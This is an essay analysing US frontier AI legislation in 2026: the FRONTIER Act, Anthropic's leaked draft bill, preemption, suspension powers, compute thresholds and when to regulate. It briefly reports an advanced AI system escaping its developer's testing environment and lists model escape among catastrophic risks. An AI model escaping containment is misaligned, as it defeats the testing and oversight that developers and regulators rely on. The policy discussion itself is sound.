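Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI almost certainly belong in the top tier, and Anthropic probably does too. The tests count the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, so a start-up joins the top tier as soon as a company large enough to meet them buys it.

Moving the challenger out of the top tier matters for competition because a fixed evaluation cost is a larger share of a smaller company's AI spending. Suppose a licensed evaluation costs $20 million a year. A company at the bottom of the top tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the evaluation would add 0.6 per cent to its AI spending. It would add 6 per cent for a company that spends $1 billion over three years. The June draft would have imposed this cost on any such company with enough revenue, and the July bill removes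 it.

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described its targets as "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's text mostly fits that description. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model has no duties under the bill, and one that fine-tunes another company's model seems to have none either.

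The research company in the table shows a weakness in the tiers. A developer must meet both tests to enter a higher tier, so one that spends billions but sells nothing would never need an audit, however dangerous its models. The rules would not apply to developers that stay under 10²⁶ operations.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, reviews the thresholds every two years and may only raise them. The bill requires this official to set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose work poses a catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, but the official cannot lower one that turns out to be too high. A firm that wants to escape coverage can therefore lobby the official, while campaigners who want wider coverage have to go back to Congress.

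It is hard to argue that the FRONTIER Act as a whole raises rivals' costs, because its heaviest duties fall on the leading companies and a challenger has to grow very large before they apply to it. Between June and July, however, the sponsors weakened oversight of medium-sized developers and dropped the whistleblower protections. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the draft. Nobody has published evidence of what the companies asked for in those seven weeks, so there is no basis yet for saying they captured the changes.

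### Stopping a model

The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend a model after making a preliminary finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is not in the summary of the June draft. The order takes effect when the company receives it, but the company first gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a full written finding, lasts 90 days and is renewable. The penalty for disobeying is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeys wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

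A developer can ask the department for a hearing but, except on constitutional grounds, cannot go to court until the department issues a final order. A company with sales of $20 billion a year would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue if it were offline for 45 days, and some customers would switch permanently to a rival. A secretary who favoured one developer could do great damage to another before a judge saw the case. That would be capture of enforcement, and small firms would be the least able to survive it. The bill's safeguards are time limits, a hearing at which the department must justify its order, and a requirement that Congress receive a copy of the order within three days.

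### What the states would lose

In exchange for these duties, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how businesses use AI, and their laws protecting children. This preemption is narrower than the June draft's but has no expiry date.

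The preemption clause also covers any developer of an AI model, while the federal duties that replace the state laws begin at 10²⁶ operations. A state couldn't require incident reports from a company whose model took half that much computing power, and federal law wouldn't require them either.

The federal bill is stricter about incidents than the California law it would displace. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, but the federal definition has no such condition. Representative Erin Houchin, another Republican sponsor, pointed out when the bill appeared that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. Under the bill, a developer would have to report such an escape even if it hurt nobody, provided the model was above the threshold.

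### The draft Anthropic circulated

In June, Anthropic had proposed tougher rules than any of these. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to block dangerous models that went beyond both current law and "existing proposals in Congress", with fines tied to worldwide revenue. It also said Congress should preempt state law only with a federal regime at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

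On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September and still unfinished, with an empty findings section and three possible titles. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and uses a revenue test of $500 million for its upper tier. The table compares all three texts.

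| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an outside evaluator | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The largest developers, using a $500 million revenue test |
| Who vouches for evaluators | Commerce Department, by licence | Commerce Department, by licence | The evaluators themselves |
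| Who can stop a model | Nobody under this draft | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Preemption | Laws aimed at model development, for three years | State duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | The same areas, plus state orders suspending a model |

The first objection to Anthropic's draft bill concerned its rules for evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. But the department could not set standards for evaluators or require them to have a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks.

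If one self-certified evaluator charges $5 million and asks difficult questions for two months, and another charges $1 million and finishes in a week, the draft gives their reports the same legal standing. A developer in a hurry will hire the second, and a careful developer that hires the first pays $4 million more than its rival for no legal advantage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the second evaluator risks losing its licence, but only for work on very large developers. The yearly audits of middle-tier developers don't require a licence.

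The draft would also make it hard to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a court in Washington that the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and that it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode points out that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin thinks the draft would make it harder for courts to restrain a frontier developer than it is under existing law, because it would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

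Some of the criticism of Anthropic's draft also applies to the FRONTIER Act, the House bill. Both prevent other federal officials from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act does this by making the secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Both bills also use the same figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The important difference is that a company must stop its model before contesting an order under the FRONTIER Act, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to make its case before a model can be suspended.

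The draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in a few respects. Hashim says it has good provisions on companies' security and includes ways to deal with models that escape containment or automate AI research. Its lower computing threshold would also cover more models. But the Commerce Department could never update what counts as safe, and states would be preempted, so any stricter rule would need another act of Congress.

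### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the statement and argues with it point by point.

Cimino said that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's June ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Cimino called the language on preemption "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not constrain regulation at some level. The casualty and damage figures came from California law, and Cimino agreed that it was probably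 time to reconsider them.

Cimino conceded less on stopping models. The company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces or chemicals, but thought the power to halt a model was large enough to need protection against abuse. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that a court can issue a temporary order under workplace safety law without first notifying the employer, and that the comparison fails because a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. Mowshowitz also argued that the government had already shown it could take a model down when it did so with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That action was improvised and damaged trust in American technology, in Mowshowitz's view, and a formal procedure with a quick appeal would be an improvement.

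Anthropic's fear of arbitrary government action is therefore reasonable, and involving a court would protect every developer, including small ones without political connections. But that explains only the provisions on stopping a model, not why evaluators should certify themselves or why the department should have no power to set standards for them.

### Two opposite accusations

When Amodei asked for tougher rules in June, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of raising rivals' costs by seeking strict regulation to lock in its dominance. By October the charge was corrosive capture, that Anthropic wanted weak regulation to protect its business. A company could try both, for instance by supporting rules that match its existing practice and resisting stricter ones.

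In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made a version of the argument about raising rivals' costs. He accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that hurt start-ups. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that it had supported SB 53 partly because the bill exempted firms with less than $500 million in revenue. His reply answers the accusation well for small firms, but not for competitors of Anthropic's size.

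The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic supports regulation in order to burden its competitors. In a second essay on pacing the frontier, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five kinds of safety regulation for the whole industry and noted that Anthropic had already adopted some of them voluntarily. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. A company trying to burden its competitors might ask Congress to impose its own practices on everyone, but an executive who sincerely believed in the rules would also adopt them early and ask others to do the same. Only support for a rule that would burden Anthropic more than its rivals could distinguish the two motives.

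The leaked draft is the better test, because it shows what the company was willing to put into law when it expected few people to read it. Its $500 million threshold would require evaluations of some medium-sized challengers that the FRONTIER Act exempts, since the Act's threshold of $5 billion over three years averages about $1.7 billion a year. That would raise rivals' costs slightly, and self-certified evaluators would keep the expense low. The draft's larger effect would be to loosen oversight of the leading companies, including Anthropic. On the evidence so far, the October critics have a stronger case than the June ones.

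But the draft isn't an example of successful capture. It had no sponsor, and within days of publication the company promised to rewrite part of it, as Bernstein's theory would predict. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) attributes the discovery to three people who knew of the company's efforts. If they had kept quiet, congressional offices could have copied the wording without knowing that anyone objected.

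### An agreement to slow down

Amodei's first essay on pacing, published in September, argued for controlling how fast the most capable models advance. But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint promise to delay new models looks much like such an agreement. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers discuss safety. Altman thought developers could work on safety without waiting for a waiver.

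On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, arguing that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

The subscribers have a difficult case. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he thought an agreement would be illegal without it, which is weak evidence that the companies had already made an agreement. Businesses are also free to lobby together. In 1961 the Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt the trucking industry, their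 main competitor. Under that decision, leading AI companies could ask Congress together for a compulsory slowdown even if they hoped it would hold back their rivals.

Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders depends on which companies it binds. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead of a challenger. If only the leading companies stop for six months, the challenger halves the gap. If a law stops everyone for six months, the gap stays at twelve months, and the challenger has to pay its staff and investors for another half-year with less revenue than the leader. A voluntary agreement among the leaders is thus the kind of slowdown that helps entrants most, but antitrust law also treats it most harshly. It also has a downside for customers, because companies that have agreed to delay a product no longer compete to improve it.

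Congress has made a similar narrow exemption before, in the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about digital threats without antitrust risk. The June draft would have extended that law to 2035. Warning other companies about a dangerous AI capability is much closer to sharing threat information than agreeing on release dates is. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, published the views of antitrust specialists in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the specialists opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would suit the discussions that Amodei described, since the Justice Department already lets companies ask in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The department could still act if talks about safety became talks about prices or release dates.

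### What is left for the next Congress

By early December Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act. Representative Peters had warned in July that "the window to get AI policy right is closing". The members elected on 3 November take their seats in early January, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Supporters would have to introduce the Act again and rebuild its bipartisan backing in committees whose membership will have changed.

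Hashim argues that a summer of incidents with AI systems and warnings from companies' own employees have made a stronger law possible since the sponsors wrote the bill. Copying the compromises of July would, in Hashim's view, waste the opportunity. When the bill appeared, Representative Suhas Subramanyan, a Democratic sponsor, defended it as imperfect but able to pass and be signed, and called it only a first step. But its preemption clause has no expiry date, so states could not take the next step on audits or reporting if Congress failed to.

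Delay also changes the bargain, because developers will soon be preparing reports and audits under three state laws, with New York's and Illinois's taking effect in January 2027. Once developers have paid for that work, preemption will be worth less to them. Some may come to prefer the state rules, as Monsanto came to prefer the EPA's, while others will have more specific duties that they want a federal law to remove.

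## When to set rules for frontier AI

Congress will have to start again on frontier AI in January, so legislators can reconsider when to set rules as well as what they should say. Some advisers want binding duties at once, others would rely on existing law, and others would begin with disclosure and add duties later. All of them are guessing about politics as well as technology, because by the time legislators understand AI, they may be too weak politically to regulate it.

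### Acting before the industry grows stronger

*Regulating AI* (Callander 2024) describes the regulation of a new technology as a race between policymakers and a rising interest group. If policymakers knew the best rule, they could impose it while the industry was weak. They don't know the best rule for AI, and they learn mostly by watching people use the technology. But use also makes the companies richer, and by the time policymakers know what to do, the companies may be able to stop them.

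Revenue does not automatically give an industry political power. In Callander's account, that power depends on how many voters work for the industry and its suppliers, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it can give, and whether its supporters live where elections are decided. Money alone can bring considerable influence. The cryptocurrency industry became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Lobbying on AI has also grown, and Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people lobbying on it in 2023.

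Callander also expects delay to entrench the first companies, which can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. A newcomer with a different kind of model then has a reason to imitate the leaders, so that they cannot turn the law against it, and nobody explores the alternatives.

This is a good argument for acting quickly, but the industry was never weak. Google, Microsoft and Meta were already among the richest companies in the world when ChatGPT appeared, and Monsanto was already large in 1986. Rich companies have not always won, though, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 against pausing state AI laws. They also disagree with each other. In September, Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety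 Bill*. Callander welcomes such splits because companies that lobby against each other reveal what they know.

Another reason to act quickly is that public worry fades. Bernstein thought an industry had the least influence just after an outcry, and the GDPR gained its strictest supporters after the Snowden revelations. But Congress can write bad laws in a hurry. It passed FOSTA during the outcry over Backpage, but prosecutors then hardly used it, and several small sites closed.

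Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Congress waited too long to regulate social media. They compare the problem to "technical debt", the shortcuts in code that slow down all later work. They think government builds up a similar debt when it handles new technologies with laws written for other industries. In their view, its failure to deal with the problems of social media, search, cloud computing and data brokers led to concentration, secrecy and surveillance. AI companies now train on data from those markets and reach customers through the same search engines and app stores.

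The history supports only part of this argument. Nobody knows whether a strict American law in 2005 would have kept social media competitive, and Europe's weakly enforced 1995 data law did not stop American companies from leading there. The point about neighbouring markets is stronger. A law that covers only frontier models would not affect Google's position in search and phones, which may matter more to an entrant than a yearly audit.

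Ramzanali and Lenhart also show that the executive branch regulates AI while Congress waits. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Private talks favor well-connected companies, so having no statute also creates a risk of capture.

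### When harm cannot be undone

If a harm is permanent, a legislature cannot undo it by regulating later. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology has a probability *μ* of causing a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, with a yearly rate *λ*, and damages every industry that uses the technology. Each of those industries has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back. People learn only from whether the disaster has happened yet, so each year without one makes them more optimistic. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent probability and assume that a disaster, if one is coming,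 takes 20 years on average. The probability falls to 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster, 8 per cent after twenty and 3 per cent after forty.

An industry should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the loss it should expect from being trapped. In a simplified form:

*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* × [ *Q*<sub>O</sub> / (*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*δ* − 1) × *Q*<sub>N</sub> / (*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>) ]

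Here *Q*<sub>N</sub> and *Q*<sub>O</sub> are the industry's output with the new and old technologies, *g*<sub>N</sub> and *g*<sub>O</sub> are their growth rates, *ρ* is the interest rate used to value the future, and *δ* is the damage as a multiple of the new output. The product *μλη* is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the industry. The bracket is the industry's total loss over all future years if that happens.

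In the paper's example, output grows by 2 per cent a year with the old technology and 2.6 per cent with the new one, the interest rate is 4 per cent, and there is an even chance of being trapped. After 20 years without damage, the new technology produces 12.7 per cent more than the old one. An industry should switch if the potential damage equals its output, because the expected loss is then 10.5 per cent of old output, less than the gain. If the potential damage is twice its output, the expected loss is 27 per cent and the industry should wait. Only about 3 per cent of industries should have switched by then, and it takes about 40 years for all of them to switch.

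If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so when those abilities improve quickly, a permanent harm becomes far larger than the loss from a few years' delay.

Private firms switch to a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. A tax can correct this. For an industry that would cause damage of four times its output and bear half of that damage, the right tax after 20 years is about a third of its old output. If government cannot set a separate tax for each industry, it can still do some good by barring the most dangerous uses until enough years have passed without such damage.

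The model supports limits before any harm appears, provided the harm would be large and hard to reverse. But its limits start strict and loosen, whereas the frontier AI laws start light and might tighten. The model also leaves out lobbying, and loosening would need a government that can remove a restriction once it has outlived its purpose. The ban on new trunk airlines lasted forty years, and the Department of Agriculture still applies its 1987 test to engineered crops.

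Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Callander thinks most learning comes from use, and cites work by the economist Joshua Gans in which it can be best to speed up adoption to learn sooner. The right assumption depends on the harm. Laboratory testers can learn a good deal about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but much less about how chatbots affect schools.

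### Leaving AI to general law

*Law Proofing the Future* makes the fullest case for waiting. It argues that people have greeted new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, with wonder, then fear, then legislation. In its view, general law already covers most of the harm, since the law of fraud and negligence applies whether or not a machine was involved. General law also applies to every firm alike, and judges adapt it case by case.

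*Law Proofing the Future* also warns of "ossification", where changing a rule takes so many steps that agencies leave it outdated or turn to informal guidance, which is harder for outsiders to challenge. The American crop rules are an example. Economic theory gives some support too. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing technologies and finds that liability after harm occurs often works better than restrictions beforehand, though this depends heavily on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits.

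General law can also get a new technology wrong. In 1995 ordinary libel law penalised Prodigy for removing offensive posts, and Congress had to intervene. General law can be slow too: juries were holding social media companies liable for harm in 2026, 22 years after Facebook's founding. Damages are also a weak deterrent when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. A company worth $10 billion that might cause $100 billion of harm can lose only a tenth of that amount. General law therefore works better against defamation and fraud than against the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address.

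The policy writer Dean Ball accepts that frontier AI needs special oversight but doubts that a central regulator could keep up. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. In return, certified developers would get a safe harbour from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The bodies would compete, so they could try different methods.

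Ball's plan would remove some of the general law that *Law Proofing the Future* relies on. It also differs from Section 230, which protected every website for free from its first day. Developers would have to pay for certification, probably a largely fixed cost, and those that could not afford it would face lawsuits that their certified rivals escaped. Ball includes safeguards against certifying bodies competing to be lenient, but a careless developer could choose not to be certified.

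Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed another private scheme in summer 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. Altman and the heads of SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws Congress passed and answers to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version would have little to enforce until Congress passed AI laws.

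### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows what the choice between acting now and waiting depends on. A legislature is considering two safety rules over a ten-year period, and after two years everyone will know which one is right. The right rule would benefit the public by $1 billion a year, and the wrong one would cost it the same amount. The legislature can pass its best guess now, with a 60 per cent chance of being right, or wait two years and pass the right rule, unless the industry has by then become strong enough to block it.

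Acting now is worth $0.2 billion a year at first, or $0.4 billion over two years. Over the following eight years, a correct guess brings $8 billion, and so does a wrong guess that the legislature manages to replace. A wrong guess that survives costs $8 billion. If the chance of replacing a wrong rule is 40 per cent, acting now is worth

0.4 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 8) = $4.6 billion.

Waiting is worth $8 billion multiplied by the chance that the late rule passes.

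| Chance that the industry blocks a late rule | Chance of replacing a wrong early rule | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | $4.6 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 50% | 10% | $2.6 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 20% | 40% | $4.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 80% | 10% | $2.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

The answer depends mainly on whether a wrong rule is harder to replace than a new rule is to pass. If the two are equally hard, acting now is always better here, because even a rule based on a doubtful guess is slightly better than no rule for the first two years. A rule becomes harder to replace once somebody profits from it, as Monsanto did from the EPA's approval of insecticidal crops.

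The case for acting now also depends on how likely the guess is to be right. With three equally likely rules instead of two, the guess would be right only a third of the time, and waiting would be better even if replacing a rule were as easy as passing one. The risk of permanent harm favours acting now. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a $50 billion disaster in the first two years that only the right rule would prevent. Acting now then gains another $1.5 billion, raising the second row from $2.6 billion to $4.1 billion, just ahead of waiting.

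Past rules suggest that an early law is unlikely to be replaced. Late rules do sometimes pass, as the GDPR did, though businesses weakened it before it passed. The case for acting early therefore depends on either a real prospect of disaster or a law that is unusually easy to change.

### Starting with disclosure

A legislature can also start with duties that are useful whichever rule turns out to be right. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly impose duties of this kind. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

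In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes starting with a national registry. Developers of the most advanced models would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of, but would not have to meet any standard. Officials would learn about the technology from these reports, and the registry could grow into a regulator if the evidence justified one. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work, so officials could quickly take a dangerous model off the market by suspending its registration. This power would bring the registry close to approval regulation, except that approval would be automatic until officials withdrew it.

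*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad requirements, such as that frontier systems be safe and secure. Regulators would watch closely how developers met them, build their own expertise, and write more specific rules over time. The plan assumes developers can cope with uncertainty. Google can, but a challenger with one lawyer may not be able to. Broad wording also has a poor record, since broadcasters with lawyers decided much of what radio's "public interest" standard came to mean.

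In the worked example, suppose a disclosure law is worth $0.1 billion a year and gives legislators evidence that cuts the industry's chance of blocking the later rule from 50 to 35 per cent. Starting with disclosure is then worth $5.7 billion, more than either alternative in the first row. But if disclosure satisfies the public and the chance of blocking rises to 60 per cent, starting with disclosure is worth $3.9 billion, slightly less than waiting. Peck suspects that the 1986 biotechnology framework had that effect on Congress.

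The safest course is to write the later duties into the first law, along with the conditions that bring them into force. Choosing those conditions is hard. For example, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when AI capabilities advance twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from a report on Anthropic by METR, the research group where Cotra works, that the company had apparently crossed it already.

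METR's investigators had unusually deep access to the company, but readers could still disagree because the threshold depends on how fast progress would have been without AI. A law would work better if it relied on conditions that officials can observe, such as a serious incident or a result on a set test, and if someone other than the developer decided whether they had occurred. Developers can still game these conditions by training for a known test, and a company has a reason to report less if its reports would bring stricter rules.

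### How a computing threshold goes out of date

Legislators set their computing thresholds only in the last few years, so the thresholds can show how quickly an early rule becomes outdated. Caputo (2025) explains their appeal in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. For several years, a model's abilities grew predictably with the data and computing power used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Only a few companies could afford the largest runs, so regulators could use a single threshold to identify the firms to watch and exempt everyone else.

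Caputo warned that companies were running out of good training text, and that gains were coming instead from "reasoning" models, which do more computing when they answer. The first part was premature. Charts published with Kaplan's article show that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, kept falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The second part has held up better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

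Greater efficiency has done more to undermine the thresholds. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there thinks the largest Claude models may still be above the threshold. McCandlish added that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

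Ball estimated that efficiency improves by around 400 per cent a year, or a factor of five. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic has proposed since June, would make up for about 17 months of progress. A fixed threshold therefore misses some strong models, and as cheaper chips bring more small firms over it, it also catches some weak ones.

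David Sacks, the former White House adviser, warned that the lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, could burden smaller developers and favour richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put the leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher. In October he had said that Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right about any duty that depends only on computing power, but a revenue test keeps the expensive duties away from start-ups.

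McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. If so, Anthropic is asking for a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, which is hard to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs. This evidence is modest, though, because only Anthropic has seen its figures, and a developer with a model above 10²⁶ already has most of the company-wide duties.

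Each replacement for a fixed number has a drawback. The EU's AI Act treats 10²⁵ operations only as a presumption. The Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities, and must keep the criteria up to date. This approach is more durable than a fixed number, but Caputo expects officials to rely on the number anyway, because only the number gives them a clear cutoff.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can monitor AI well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers this measure much better than computing power alone. But a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and developers could use the pause to find better training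 methods.

Ball would regulate companies rather than models, because training methods change faster than the list of leading firms. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act similarly depend on a company's revenue and spending. This approach works as long as only rich companies can build dangerous models. But Ball expects any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so small firms will soon be able to build what only the leaders can build now.

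### Design choices that limit entrenchment

Size tiers do the most to keep fixed compliance costs off entrants. But danger does not always grow with revenue, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's model the strictness of a rule depends on the possible damage, not the size of the firm. A legislature can reduce this conflict by applying some duties to more firms than others. Incident reporting costs little, so it can apply to every developer of a capable model, while yearly evaluations apply only to firms that can afford them. Phasing in the costly duties over several years after a firm crosses the size threshold would also weaken its incentive to stop growing or sell itself.

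An agency that can move thresholds in both directions can correct one that was wrong from the start or has become wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, the agency could only raise thresholds, so it could not cover efficient models that now fall below the threshold. But the power to lower a threshold also gives every firm near it a reason to lobby the agency, and leaves investors unable to tell which rules a start-up will face in three years. A formula tied to the largest recent training run would give firms less opportunity to lobby. However, developers usually keep their training figures secret, so the agency would need confidential reports like those Hadfield proposes.

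An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule. In the worked example, if the early rule lapses after two years and the legislature must vote again, then in every row acting now is worth $0.4 billion more than waiting. In the second row, where wrong rules are hard to replace, the value of acting now rises from $2.6 billion to $4.4 billion. In the last row, where the industry is strong, it falls from $2.6 billion to $2.0 billion, because companies can now end a good rule by blocking its renewal.

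What lapses on the expiry date therefore matters more than the date itself. If preemption or a safe harbour lapses, companies have to ask Congress for it again and probably offer something in exchange. If a safety duty lapses, campaigners have to fight for it again. The June draft of the federal law limited preemption to three years, while preemption in the FRONTIER Act has no time limit. Expiry also prolongs uncertainty, and European start-ups lost the most investment in the first months of the GDPR, when it was unclear what the law would mean in practice.

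A review clause is milder, since it requires someone to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force. Britain, for example, must keep its £250 million fee threshold under review. Reviews are easy to ignore, so a good clause would set a date, make the agency publish its evidence and require the legislature to vote on the result.

Evaluators are more independent if the developer neither chooses nor pays them. An agency could collect a fee in proportion to revenue and assign an evaluator to each company. At 0.1 per cent, a leader with $20 billion in revenue would pay $20 million, and a challenger with $1 billion would pay $1 million for the same check. This would remove the fixed cost and the temptation to hire a lenient evaluator, but it would also end the competition through which Ball hopes evaluators will find better methods. Companies would have a reason to lobby the agency over its choice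 of evaluators, and most of the money would still come from the largest companies.

Open rule-making, in which agencies publish drafts, record their meetings with companies and answer comments, would have let outsiders see what the biotechnology trade association saw in 1986. Publicity has already influenced one bill. Within days of the leak of its draft, Anthropic promised to revise it. But companies have the resources to comment on everything, as the thousands of amendments to the GDPR suggest, and every extra step makes a rule slower to correct. A published log of who asked for which change takes an agency little time, whereas a long formal procedure can push the agency towards the informal guidance that *Law Proofing the Future* warns about.

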